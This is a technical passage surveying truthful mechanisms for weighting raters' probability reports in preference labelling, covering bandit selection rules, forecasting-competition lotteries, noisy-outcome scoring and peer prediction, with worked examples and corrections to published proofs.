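A developer may want to follow several raters in each round. Sadeghi and Fazel study a system that receives reports from all raters and then chooses m raters, while each rater tries to maximise their chance of being chosen in the next round.

They first consider running WSU with each possible panel treated as a single rater. This has low regret, but the number of panels soon becomes unmanageable. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five raters from 50.

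They also analyse a method that needs much less computation, which adds random noise to each rater's total past loss and picks the m raters with the lowest results. The method is approximately truthful when the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, but they find that it is not truthful with Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. This is because one extra unit of loss changes the probability of a given result by at most a fixed factor under Laplace noise, while under Gaussian noise there is no such limit for a rater who is far behind or far ahead.

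That method applies when the quality of a panel is the average quality of its members. A developer might instead want at least one member of each panel to be right, and then a second rater with the same strengths adds little. For this case, Sadeghi and Fazel run m truthful single-rater algorithms side by side, each filling one seat.

### When the system asks only one rater per round

Collecting reports takes money and time, so a system may ask just one rater in each round and use his answer as the label. It then gets no information about how the other raters would have done. If it keeps choosing the rater who looks best so far, it may never find a better one. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who must choose between slot machines and sees only the payout from the one he plays.

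The usual remedy is importance weighting. The system divides the asked rater's loss by the probability p with which it chose him, and records a loss of 0 for everyone else. If the system asks a rater 10% of the time and his loss is 0.2, his estimated loss is 2 when he is asked and 0 otherwise, which averages to his true loss of 0.2.

EXP3, the standard algorithm for this problem, applies the exponential update to these estimates. Hao and Duan prove that it isn't truthful. Dividing by p also magnifies the exaggeration the update encourages. In the first round with N raters, p is 1/N, so the asked rater's effective step is N times the nominal one. With ten raters and a nominal step of 0.05, the effective step is 0.5, and a rater who believes 0.7 and wants more weight would report about 0.75.

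WSU cannot use the estimates directly either. They can be far larger than 1, and a large one could make a share negative. Freeman and colleagues therefore mix in some random choice, with a proportion γ, so that the chance of asking a rater is

p = (1 − γ)·s + γ/N

They call the result WSU-UX, for "uniform exploration". Every rater now has at least a γ/N chance of being asked, so no estimate can exceed N/γ. The shares stay valid as long as αN/γ is at most 0.5. The asked rater's next share is

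s·[1 − α(1 − s)·ℓ/p]

The system fixes s and p before the rater answers, so his next share of the weight is a linear function of his loss, and honest reporting is again his best strategy. The random choice does not affect this, because he cannot change γ/N.

However, the asked rater never gains share. He keeps his share if his answer is perfect and loses some of it otherwise, and the other raters gain whatever he loses. A rater who cares only about his next share would therefore prefer to decline the question. The published rule assumes that he always answers. A developer could discourage refusals by scoring each one as a loss of 1, since an honest answer has an expected loss of at most 0.25.

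The other drawback is slow learning. Freeman and colleagues prove a regret bound of

2·(4T)^(2/3)·(N ln N)^(1/3)

For five raters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 4,700, or 0.47 per round. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 per round, and the bound falls below that only after about 66,000 rounds. EXP3 has regret of order √(TN ln N) when raters are honest. In 2020, Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm could match this regret.

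### Truthful selection with lower regret

*Incentive-compatible Bandits* answered this question in 2024. It reports that WSU-UX has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3), no matter how the operator sets α and γ. But it also presents three truthful rules with regret of about order √T.

The first makes a small correction to WSU-UX, multiplying the loss by 1 − α/p before dividing it by p. WSU-UX uses a linear factor, 1 − x, which is close to exp(−x) when x is small but noticeably lower when x is large. Importance weighting makes x large for raters whom the system seldom asks, so WSU-UX penalises them too heavily, and a good rater who starts badly may struggle to recover. If the system asks a rater 5% of the time, he loses 1 and α = 0.01, his factor is 0.80 under WSU-UX, 0.84 with the correction and 0.82 with the exponential, leaving aside the adjustment for the average loss.

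The correction is slightly too large because an exact one would depend on the square of the loss, so the update would no longer be linear in the loss and honest reporting might not be optimal. With the approximate correction, regret is of order √(NT ln N), the same as for EXP3.

The theorem sets γ to αN/2, which looks like a misprint because the paper's own condition requires at least 2αN. With the printed value, p could fall below α, which would make 1 − α/p negative and let the rater gain share by being wrong. Setting γ to 2αN avoids this and leaves the order of the regret unchanged.

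The second rule, LB-Prod, does without importance weighting. It uses the asked rater's loss as it stands and divides the share he gives up among the others in proportion to the squares of their shares. If rater a is the one asked and Q is the sum of everyone's squared shares, the update is

sₐ(t+1) = sₐ·[1 − αℓ·(1 − sₐ²/Q)]

sᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ·[1 + αℓ·sᵢ·sₐ/Q] for every other rater i

Suppose three raters have equal shares, α is 0.3, and the rater who is asked has a loss of 0.6. His share falls from 0.333 to 0.293, and each of the others rises to 0.353. Since no loss exceeds 1, the shares stay positive for any α below 1, and the system needs no extra random choice.

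Without the division by p, the system learns more slowly about raters it rarely asks, but it avoids the sudden large penalties that caused the problem in WSU-UX. The regret bound grows with √(NT ln T). For five raters and 10,000 rounds, it is about 1,970, or 0.20 per round, less than half the bound for WSU-UX.

A third rule in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* has regret of order √(NT) in the worst case, but only of order ln T if each rater's losses come from a fixed distribution and one rater is best on average. All three rules are truthful for raters who want to be asked in the next round. The paper leaves open whether they are truthful for raters who look further ahead.

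### Hao and Duan's mixed selection rule

Hao and Duan propose their own rule for asking one rater per round. It keeps a score g for each rater, which starts at 1, and sets his weight to

w = (1 − β)·g + β

The constant β keeps every weight above zero. The system asks each rater with probability p = w / Σw and then updates the asked rater's score:

g(t+1) = g(t)·[1 − α·ℓ·(1 − α/p)/p]

All other scores stay the same. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* applies the same correction factor, 1 − α/p, to WSU-UX. Hao and Duan set α = √(ln N / (7NT)) and β = 2αN, which keeps p at or above 2α, so the factor stays positive.

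The rater has the same objective as in the version where everyone reports, and the proof takes the same form. Hao and Duan show that an honest report maximises the rater's expected next weight, given his current chance of being asked, and then extend this to all later rounds in one sentence.

That sentence leaves out how today's report affects later selection. A lower weight makes the system less likely to ask the rater again, but it also makes each later penalty larger, because the system divides his loss by a smaller p. Hao and Duan acknowledge, in a footnote on other possible objectives, that reports change future selection probabilities and that this makes truthfulness hard to prove. The same difficulty applies to the objective they use.

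The two effects largely cancel. Averaged over whether the system asks him, a rater's score shrinks by the factor

1 − αℓ + α²ℓ/p

Only the last term depends on p, and α² is small. Suppose two raters have weights of 1, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, which is close to what the formulas give for five rounds. The system asks one who believes 0.8, expects to believe 0.5 if asked again in the next round, and cares only about his weight after that round. His best report is about 0.79998, so exact truthfulness fails, though trivially here. Hao and Duan give no bound for the general case.

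The distortion is larger if the rater wants to be asked, which is his only way to influence the labels under this rule. When the system asks him, the others' weights do not change, so his chance of being asked next is w / (w + W) with W fixed. Each extra unit of weight adds less to that chance than the one before, so he prefers a safer report. In the same two-rater example, he would report about 0.79. With five raters and 2,500 rounds, α is much smaller, and he would report about 0.799 in the first round.

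The regret theorem has a more serious problem. Hao and Duan claim that regret is at most 2√(7NT ln N). One step of the proof uses 2β/N as an upper bound on 1/N, which is valid only if β is at least 0.5, but the proof assumes that β is at most 0.5.

The rule itself can have linear regret, so a better proof cannot fix this error. Scores never rise, so unless the best rater is almost perfect, everyone's score eventually becomes tiny compared with β. All the weights are then close to β, and the system chooses raters almost at random.

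Suppose the best of five raters has an average loss of 0.1, the other four always lose 0.25, and there are 100,000 rounds. The best rater's chance of being asked rises to about 0.73 a third of the way through, then falls to about 0.23 by the end, barely above its starting value of 0.2. With more rounds, the system spends an even larger fraction of them choosing raters almost at random, so its regret per round does not go to zero.

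Hao and Duan's simulation does not reveal the problem because its best rater is never off by more than 0.1. His loss is therefore at most 0.01 per round, and his score hardly falls over 2,500 rounds.

The corrected version of WSU-UX avoids this because its shares always add up to 1, so the proportion of random choice stays at γ. It is also truthful for raters who want to be asked in the next round. A developer who can ask only one rater at a time should therefore use that version or LB-Prod.

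## Raters who plan ahead for their share

Under the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), honesty maximises a rater's expected share in the next round. A rater who cares about his share several rounds from now also has to consider how fast it will grow in between, which depends on how much he already has.

### Two rounds of WSU

With two raters, WSU changes the first rater's share s by

α·s·(1 − s)·(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

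where ℓ₁ is his loss and ℓ₂ the other rater's. The factor s(1 − s) is largest at a share of one half and falls to zero at both ends. If he expects to outperform the other rater in the next round, each extra unit of share is therefore worth less to him the more he has. He behaves like someone who dislikes risk, and shades his report to keep his share steadier. If he expects to do worse than the other rater, he prefers a wider spread.

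Freeman and colleagues prove with a two-round example that honesty can be suboptimal for raters who plan ahead for their share. The first rater believes 0.7 in round one and 0.6 in round two. The other rater reports 0.4 and then 0. In round two, the first rater expects a loss of 0.24 for themselves and 0.6 for the other, a margin of 0.36. With α = 0.5, the first rater's share then grows on average from s to s + 0.18·s(1 − s).

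| First report | Share after round 1 if y = 1 | Share after round 1 if y = 0 | Expected share after round 1 | Expected share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.5338 | 0.4588 | 0.511250 | 0.556015 |
| 0.694 (best) | 0.5333 | 0.4598 | 0.511246 | 0.556019 |

The best first report is 0.694, which gains him about 0.000004 of the total weight. It follows from the odds formula for raters who value later weights: he multiplies his honest odds by the value of extra share after outcome 1, divided by its value after outcome 0. Here those values are 0.988 and 1.014. (The published proof says that reporting 0.699 beats honesty for any α above 0.0703. With its arithmetic corrected, the threshold is about 0.149, though smaller misreports pay at smaller steps.)

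Over two rounds, the distortion shrinks with the square of α, and at α = 0.05 he would move his report by only 0.00006. But the distortion is larger over more rounds. If 100 more rounds like the second one follow, and he cares about his share at the end, his best first report at α = 0.05 is roughly 0.695. That is still a small error in a label, but a developer who wants exact honesty from raters who plan ahead needs a different mechanism.

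### A lottery for each event

Such a mechanism came from research on forecasting competitions, where many people predict a series of events and only the best forecaster wins a prize. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain why choosing the forecaster with the best total score fails to encourage honesty. Suppose two forecasters predict one event, and the first believes its probability is 0.8 while the second believes it is 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event does not occur, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 0.9 while the second stays honest, she wins when the event occurs, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

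Real contestants do this. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, ran a contest in 2017 to predict college basketball games. The winner told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic method of picking the winner can make honest reporting strictly best. For a given set of events, such a method has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports. Some dishonest reports must therefore do exactly as well as the honest one. Random selection avoids this, because every small change in a report can slightly change the chance of winning.

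Their mechanism for many events, ELF (for "event lotteries"), awards one point per event by lottery. (The 2021 paper renames the many-event version I-ELF, but several other papers use the original name.) With N raters, the chance that rater i gets the point is

(1/N) · [1 − ℓᵢ + average loss of the other raters]

and whoever has the most points at the end wins, with ties broken at random. The chances always add up to 1. If three raters lose 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64 on an event, their chances of the point are 47%, 36% and 17%.

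To see why honesty is best, fix the points from all the other events. Let Wᵢ be the rater's chance of winning the competition if he gets this point, and W̄ his average chance if one of the others gets it. His overall chance of winning then equals an amount he cannot influence, minus

(1/N)·(Wᵢ − W̄)·ℓᵢ

In ELF, the value of today's point to a rater depends only on the other events. Getting the point can only help him, so the multiplier of ℓᵢ is never negative. He therefore does best to minimise his expected loss, which under a proper loss means reporting his belief. WSU does not guarantee this over several rounds, because today's outcome changes his share and therefore the value of gaining more.

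### Belief independence

This argument fails if the rater can learn about the other events from today's outcome, because Wᵢ and W̄ would then depend on that outcome. Witkowski and colleagues therefore assume what later work calls belief independence. For each round, the rater has a joint belief about the outcome and the other raters' reports, and nothing that happens in one round changes his beliefs about another.

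Within a round, the assumption allows a wide range of beliefs. For example, a rater may think that a colleague always knows the answer, so that the colleague's report is correlated with the outcome. Many earlier definitions of truthfulness exclude such beliefs by treating the other reports as constants.

The independence assumption is much more restrictive across rounds. Komiyama and two co-authors describe a rater who expects a rival's first-round result to reveal how good the rival is in all the other rounds. A small example shows how badly ELF can fail when a rater believes this. Two raters compete over three rounds. The first has a belief of 0.5 in round one and will know the answers in rounds two and three. The rival reports 1 in round one and is certain in every round, but is either always right or always wrong.

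If the first outcome is 0, the rival is always wrong, so the first rater is certain to win both later points and the contest, whoever wins the first point. If the first outcome is 1, the rival is always right, each later point is a coin toss, and the first point decides the contest half of the time. The first point therefore matters only if the outcome is 1, so the first rater should report 1 even though he believes the probability is 0.5.

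This assumption is demanding for weighted feedback. A developer adjusts weights because past accuracy predicts future accuracy, and raters who watch each other's results will infer the same. The assumption is most likely to hold when raters see neither the outcomes nor each other's weights until late in the process. For correlated events, Witkowski and colleagues offer a version with a single lottery, which guarantees only that the most accurate forecaster is more likely to win than any other. When events are independent, the version with many lotteries picks the most accurate forecaster with a probability that approaches 1.

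### ELF-X

A competition picks one winner at the end, but a system that collects labels needs shares in every round. Freeman and colleagues adapt the lottery by rerunning it before each round. The system discards its earlier draws, draws a new winner for every past event, and follows the rater with the most points. A rater's share is the probability that the system follows him, so a developer who wants a weighted average can estimate the shares by running the lottery many times.

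The award formula had to change first, because the original one can produce linear regret. Suppose two raters are always certain, and the first is wrong in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. The rater who is right then gets the point with probability 1, so the lottery isn't random. Before every odd round the points are tied and the system guesses, losing 0.5 on average. Before every even round the second rater leads by one point and is about to be wrong, so the system loses 1. The system therefore loses an average of 0.75 per round, while each rater loses an average of 0.5.

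ELF-X, the online version, compares each rater with the average loss of *all* raters, including himself:

(1/N) · [1 − ℓᵢ + average loss of all raters]

In the two-rater example, the correct rater now gets the point with probability 0.75. This extra randomness keeps the system from following whoever was right last. Honesty is still best for the same reason as before, and it is best for a rater's share in every later round.

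Freeman and colleagues could not prove that ELF-X has sublinear regret, but they tested it on their football forecasts. Regret per round seemed to fall, most clearly with five forecasters. ELF-X did worse than WSU on the same reports, particularly with larger groups. In a simulation with 50 forecasters and 2,500 rounds, the best group of forecasters changed halfway through. ELF-X did worse than WSU before the change and briefly better after it, probably because it had favored the first group less strongly. Freeman and colleagues expected WSU to be the better choice in practice, even with raters who plan ahead, because the gains from misreporting under WSU were so small in their examples.

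### Exact truthfulness with a regret bound

In 2025, Komiyama and co-authors gave the first mechanism with both exact truthfulness for such raters and a proof of sublinear regret. Their algorithm, FPL-ELF, turns the lottery around so that points are penalties. Before each round it goes through all past rounds and does the following for each one:

1. It picks one of the N raters at random as the candidate.
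2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is his loss in that round. Nobody else can get a point.

The system then follows the rater with the fewest points, using a little random noise to break ties. As in ELF-X, it repeats all the draws before the next round.

A rater may place any non-negative value on being selected in each later round, and may change those values over time. Honest reporting is still strictly best because it maximises his chance of selection in each later round separately. The proof requires belief independence and a strictly proper loss between 0 and 1. The regret bound also requires that the outcomes and the raters' beliefs are fixed before the process starts, so they cannot depend on the system's random draws. This excludes raters whose questions depend on what the model learned in earlier rounds.

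The randomness does two jobs. It makes a rater's chance of selection respond smoothly to his report, as in any lottery of this kind. It also provides the noise that a standard learning method, follow the perturbed leader, adds to each rater's total loss so that it does not switch every time the lead changes by a small amount. In FPL-ELF, let P be 1 if a rater gets a penalty point for a given round and 0 otherwise. The expected value of

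4N·P − 2

is exactly his loss in that round. His total points are therefore a noisy measure of his total loss.

The switch from prizes to penalties helps with the regret proof, which analyses a second version of the algorithm. This version has the same expected regret but keeps its old draws instead of redrawing before each round. In it, a leader can lose the lead only in a round where the system picks them as the candidate, which happens with probability 1/N. With prizes, a leader could lose the lead whenever the system picked anyone else, and more frequent changes of leader would raise the proof's upper bound on regret.

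For at least as many rounds as raters, the proof gives regret of order

√(TN)·log T

The authors think the logarithm comes from their method of proof, and the abstract omits it. When raters are honest anyway, ordinary algorithms achieve regret of √(T ln N), so the extra regret from guaranteeing exact honesty grows quickly with the number of raters. The constants are also large. With five raters, the bound is weaker than what always reporting 0.5 achieves until about 33,000 rounds, because one term in the proof, 16√(TN ln N), by itself exceeds 0.25 per round until then.

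The lottery learns slowly, even allowing for the looseness of the proof. Suppose one of five raters loses 0.1 in every round and the others lose 0.25. After 500 rounds, the best rater has an expected 52.5 penalty points and each of the others about 56, but chance typically moves a rater's count by about 7. FPL-ELF therefore follows the best rater only about a third of the time, while ELF-X does so a little under two thirds of the time and WSU gives that rater a share of about 95%. After 10,000 rounds, FPL-ELF follows the best rater about 85% of the time.

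Letting every rater draw a penalty in every round would speed this up, but it breaks truthfulness, even with two raters and two rounds. The value to a rater of avoiding a penalty then depends on whether his rival got one in the same round, and the rival's chance of a penalty depends on the outcome. Komiyama and co-authors, who show this, conjecture that any mechanism with this kind of exact truthfulness has regret of at least order √(NT).

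The paper also gives a version for systems that collect only one report per round. In a random fraction (N/T)^(1/3) of rounds, about 8% with five raters and 10,000 rounds, the system collects a report from a random rater and records his loss. In all other rounds it follows the rater who looks best from the recorded losses. Regret is of order T^(2/3)·N^(1/3)·log T. A report in an unrecorded round has no effect on later selection, so the rater must not know which kind of round he is in when he answers. If the system can collect a second report per round from a random rater, regret returns to order √(TN)·log T.

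### Accepting small misreports

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* takes a different route. It keeps standard learning algorithms and limits how far a sensible rater would move from his belief. The algorithms belong to the family called follow the regularised leader. Picking the rater with the best total score is fragile, since one report can change the winner. These algorithms instead choose the shares that maximise

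η · (share-weighted total score) − penalty

where the penalty grows as the shares become more concentrated. If the penalty is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread, the result is multiplicative weights, in which each share is proportional to exp(η × total score). With quadratic scores this is the same as Hedge.

For multiplicative weights, the limit on misreporting has a short derivation. Fix everything except one report and its outcome, and let s₁ and s₀ be the rater's share in some later round if this outcome is 1 or 0. A small increase in his score raises that share by η·s(1 − s) times the increase. His best report therefore satisfies

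r/(1 − r) = [q/(1 − q)] · [s₁(1 − s₁)] / [s₀(1 − s₀)]

This is the same effect as in the two-round example. But here no rater's score for the round can change by more than 1, so the last ratio lies between exp(−2η) and exp(2η). Multiplying a rater's odds by such a factor moves his report by at most η/2. The published limit of 4η is much looser and comes from an argument that also covers other penalties.

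A rater can improve any report outside this range by moving it to the edge, whatever the others report and however the other rounds turn out. Reports outside the range are therefore strictly dominated. This is true for any rater who values selection in later rounds, whatever positive weights he puts on those rounds. It also holds if he believes a colleague knows today's answer, because the colleague's score still cannot change by more than 1.

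*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* limits how far a rater's report can be from their true belief, rather than how much they can gain by lying. A developer could limit that gain just by picking raters at random most of the time, but this would weaken the incentive to be honest as much as the incentive to lie.

The effect on regret is also easy to calculate. Moving a report by η/2 changes a quadratic loss by at most η. Adding this to the textbook limit for Hedge gives

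regret ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8 + ηT

The best step is η = √(8 ln N / (9T)), which gives a bound of 3√(T ln N / 2). This happens to equal Hao and Duan's bound and is about 6% above WSU's. For five raters and 500 rounds, the step is 0.053, so no rater has a reason to misreport by more than 0.027. In the example with one better rater, that rater's share after 500 rounds is about 93%.

Multiplicative weights still requires independence between rounds. In the earlier example, the rival will turn out to be either always right or always wrong. If the rival is always wrong, the first rater's share ends close to 1 whatever he reports today, so he again ignores that case and reports as if the rival were certain to be always right. Neither approximate truthfulness nor ELF prevents this.

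### Panels of several raters

Sadeghi and Fazel extend the approximate route to systems that follow m raters at a time. Their method is follow the perturbed leader with Laplace noise. If the noise is multiplied by a scale c, they prove that a rater's best report is within

2/(c − 2)

of his belief, and that the argument carries over to raters who value selection in all later rounds. With c = √(T / ln(N/m)), regret is of order √(T ln(N/m)). If the system picks 5 raters out of 50, the limit on misreporting is 0.16 over 500 rounds and 0.03 over 10,000. The first of these is too large to be much comfort, although it is only an upper limit.

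Their alternative for panels, which runs m copies of WSU, is exactly truthful for the next round and has a regret bound larger by a factor of about √m. They compared it with the approximate method on 284 football games from the 2022–23 season, using panels of 5 from groups of 20 and 100 forecasters, and found similar regret. To imitate strategic behaviour under the approximate method, they added random errors to the forecasts, up to the theoretical limit. This favours the approximate method in one respect, because random errors partly cancel out across a panel, while raters with the same incentive may all shift their reports in the same direction.

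### Choosing between exact and approximate truthfulness

| Method | Horizon | Exactness | Independence between rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSU | Next round | Exact | Not needed | At most 2√(T ln N) |
| ELF-X | All later rounds | Exact | Needed | No proof by Freeman and colleagues; fell in tests |
| FPL-ELF | All later rounds | Exact | Needed | Order √(TN)·log T |
| Multiplicative weights | All later rounds | Within η/2 | Needed | At most 3√(T ln N / 2) |
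| Laplace noise, m raters | All later rounds | Within 2/(c − 2) | Needed | Order √(T ln(N/m)) |

For most preference labelling, approximate truthfulness is the better choice when raters plan ahead. A distortion of at most 0.027 is probably smaller than the error in a typical rater's estimate of his own belief. FPL-ELF removes this distortion, but over the same 500 rounds it gives the best rater about a third of the influence, compared with nine tenths under the approximate method. The gap widens with the number of raters, N, because the loss under FPL-ELF grows as √N rather than √(ln N).

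Exactness has advantages that regret does not measure. Komiyama and co-authors point out that a rater who has nothing to gain from strategy can focus on forming a better belief. A developer can also truthfully tell raters that honesty is always best, without adding that a small lie might sometimes help. This matters most when the raters are companies or automated systems that could easily calculate the best misreport.

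When a developer wants to pick one winner, the number of raters also affects which method has the stronger guarantee. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* gives guarantees for finding, with 90% probability, a forecaster whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. With 100 forecasters, the guarantees require about 410,000 events for ELF, the exact lottery, and 152,000 for multiplicative weights. With five forecasters, they require about 10,000 for ELF and 92,000 for multiplicative weights, and ELF keeps its advantage up to 37 forecasters. These are worst-case figures with loose constants, and the Kaggle contest, with 442 forecasters, had the equivalent of only 2,278 events.

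## Scoring reports when the outcome is noisy or never observed

The weight updates discussed so far all compare a report with an outcome. For preference feedback, the outcome could be what users later choose, an expert's verdict or a physical measurement, but many comparisons have no outcome. Hao and Duan use physical measurements for road traffic and radio channels. For radio channels, the system asks raters whether a channel is free and afterwards decodes the acknowledgement packets that devices sent over it. They point out that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check.

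The source of the outcome also determines what an honest report means. If the system scores raters against an expert's verdict, a rater does best to predict that verdict, even when he thinks the expert is wrong. If it scores them against later user choices, and users tend to pick the longer response, he does best to raise his probability for the longer one.

### Outcomes that are sometimes wrong

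Suppose the system records z instead of the true outcome y. The record is wrong with probability e, which is below one half and doesn't depend on the truth or on anybody's report. A rater with belief q then gives z = 1 the probability

(1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = q + e(1 − 2q)

Quadratic loss is strictly proper, so a rater's best report is his probability for z, the number the system scores him against. With e = 0.1, a rater who believes 0.9 reports 0.82, one who is certain reports 0.9, and one who believes 0.5 still reports 0.5. In general, a rater who believes q reports a number that is closer to 0.5 by e·|1 − 2q|.

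Hao and Duan derive the same formula and prove that recording errors add at most 2e to the average regret per round. Their proof applies the noise-free theorem without accounting for the more cautious reports, but the 2e limit still holds when they are included. The guarantee is weak unless errors are rare, because at e = 0.125 it allows an extra loss of 0.25 per round, as much as a system loses by always answering 0.5. The actual loss can be much smaller. If one rater always knows the answer and e is 0.1, a system that follows him loses only 0.01 per round.

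The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose road detectors miss a fifth of all congestion but never report congestion on a clear road. A rater who believes the probability of congestion is q then does best to report 0.8q. If he believes 0.6, he reports 0.48, which switches his label to the other response.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows e can recover the belief from the report:

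q = (r − e) / (1 − 2e)

The formula converts a report of 0.82 back to 0.9. But this works only if raters have already made the adjustment themselves. If a rater who believes 0.9 reports 0.9, the formula converts that report to certainty.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, put the correction into the score instead. They borrowed the idea from research on training models with wrong labels. For quadratic loss and equal error rates, it gives

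corrected loss = [(1 − e)(r − z)² − e(r − (1 − z))²] / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss, averaged over the recording errors, is exactly (r − y)². For example, with a report of 0.9, a true outcome of 1 and e = 0.1, the corrected loss is −0.09 when the record is right and 0.91 when it is wrong. The average is 0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.01, the true quadratic loss. Raters can therefore report what they believe, and the developer can still measure their accuracy against the truth. Liu and Chen also give a version for errors that are more likely in one direction.

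The correction makes individual scores noisier. The corrected loss can range from −0.125 to 1.125 at e = 0.1, and from −2 to 3 at e = 0.4. Before using it in a weight update, a developer can add e/(1 − 2e) and then multiply by 1 − 2e, which puts the loss between 0 and 1 without changing the best report. If errors are independent from round to round, Hao and Duan's regret bound then holds on average with its right side divided by 1 − 2e. The bound is therefore 25% higher at e = 0.1 and five times as high at e = 0.4.

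A wrong estimate of e brings back the incentive to misreport. A rater who believes 0.9 does best to report 0.8 if the developer assumes an error rate of 0.1 and the true rate is 0.2, and to report 1 if those rates are swapped. A developer who is unsure of the rate is safer erring low, because raters will then report too cautiously rather than too boldly.

Forecasting projects have used such scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that asked people how much they trusted scientific claims and gave more weight to forecasts with better surrogate scores. The paper acknowledges that, without the true answers, it is hard to tell whether the project found the best experts.

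Some outcomes are accurate but expensive to obtain, such as a specialist's check of a medical answer. The developer can collect reports on all the comparisons, check a random 10% of them, and update the weights only on those. Honesty remains strictly best as long as raters can't tell in advance which comparisons he will check, but learning is slower. For five raters and 10,000 comparisons, Hao and Duan's bound rises from 269 to about 850, or 0.085 per comparison, once the step size is adjusted.

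### Estimating reliability from agreement

Without any outcome, the developer can only compare raters with each other. The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. In its simplest form, each rater gives a plain answer, 1 or 0, and is right with some fixed probability, his reliability. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the answers and reliabilities together:

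1. Give every rater the same starting reliability, such as 0.7.
2. For each comparison, calculate the probability that the true answer is 1, given everyone's answers and reliabilities.
3. Set each rater's reliability to the fraction of his answers that were right, according to those probabilities.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

To prove that siding with the majority pays, Hao and Duan take one comparison on which all the other raters answer 1. Let γ₁ be the system's probability that the true answer is 1 if the last rater agrees, and γ₀ the probability if he answers 0. The system also starts with a prior for each rater, equivalent to a earlier answers that were right and b that were wrong. His new weight is

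(a + γ₁) / (a + b + 1) if he answers 1

(a + 1 − γ₀) / (a + b + 1) if he answers 0

Suppose there are five raters, each with a reliability of 0.7, and a = 7 and b = 3. Then γ₁ is 0.986 and γ₀ is 0.927. These values are close because the other four raters' answers outweigh any one rater's own answer. That rater gets a weight of 0.726 if he answers 1 and 0.643 if he answers 0.

Hao and Duan define an honest rater as one who draws his answer at random from his belief, so that someone at 0.3 answers 1 three times out of ten. Compared with that, always answering 1 gains

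(1 − q)(γ₁ + γ₀ − 1) / (a + b + 1)

which is 0.058 for q = 0.3. This is a strange definition of honesty. It treats a rater who believes 0.9 and always answers 1 as a liar, although 1 is the answer he thinks is right. The real problem is with raters whose belief is below 0.5. If a rater at 0.3 honestly answers 0, he could gain 0.083 by switching to 1.

The proof also assumes that the others all answer 1, but a real rater has to guess what they will say. His own opinion is usually some evidence of theirs, so siding with the expected majority often means answering honestly. He gains by lying when he expects most people to be wrong, for instance because he recognises a popular misconception, and these are the cases where a developer most needs his honest answer.

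Hao and Duan add that EM can have linear regret. In their example, one rater is always right, all the others are always wrong in the same way, and EM follows the majority. This is a fair warning, but it applies to every method that uses only the reports, because the reports would look the same if the truth were reversed and the majority were right.

### Peer prediction on one question

Peer prediction also scores raters against each other, but with a score that makes honesty an equilibrium. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. Raters give a plain answer, such as which of two responses they prefer, rather than a probability.

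An example from Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, supplies convenient numbers. Two raters both prefer the first response with probability 0.40, and both prefer the second with probability 0.30. They disagree with probability 0.15 in each direction. The developer must know these numbers, and the raters must share them as their prior. The mechanism then has three steps:

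1. The rater names the response he prefers.
2. The system calculates how likely the other rater is to prefer the first response, given that answer. This is 0.40/0.55 = 0.73 if he names the first response, and 0.15/0.45 = 0.33 if he names the second.
3. The system treats that probability as his forecast of the other rater's answer, and scores it with a proper scoring rule.

If the other rater is honest, a rater who prefers the first response has an expected quadratic loss of 0.20 for saying so and 0.35 for naming the second. For a rater who prefers the second response, the expected losses are 0.22 for honesty and 0.38 for lying. Raters never have to state a probability, because the system computes it.

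However, raters can do better by ignoring the responses. If both always name the first response, each loses only 0.07, while two honest raters lose 0.21 on average. Neither wants to deviate alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and the developer learns nothing from it. According to Shnayder and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that this is unavoidable with one question, two possible answers and two raters, if the system asks only for their answers. Experimental evidence is mixed on how much this matters in practice. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one, while Shnayder and colleagues mention another in which uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem.

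### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes the need for the developer to know the prior. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) calls it the first such mechanism for a single question. Each rater gives his own answer and also predicts what percentage of raters will give each answer. His score has two parts. One rewards an accurate prediction with a logarithmic score. The other is

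ln(actual share of raters who gave his answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of raters prefer the first of two wedding toasts, but the average prediction was 30%. Those who chose it score ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. The other toast got 60% against a predicted 70%, so its supporters score −0.15. A minority opinion can therefore earn more than a majority one, if it is more common than people expected.

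Honest answers raise a rater's expected score because people treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. A rater who prefers the first toast expects it to be more popular than the rest of the group does, so he expects his answer to be more common than the average prediction. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no more common than predicted, and this part of the score is zero.

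The argument requires a large group with a common prior, in which people with the same taste draw the same conclusion about everyone else. Raters also have to do more work. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that mechanisms of this kind will be widely adopted, because the forms are cumbersome and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

### Correlated agreement across many questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 solution requires several questions, but raters give only their answers. A rater earns 1 point if he agrees with another rater on a comparison they both judged. He loses 1 point if his answer to a second comparison matches the other rater's answer to a third. The penalty cancels out agreement that has nothing to do with the responses being compared.

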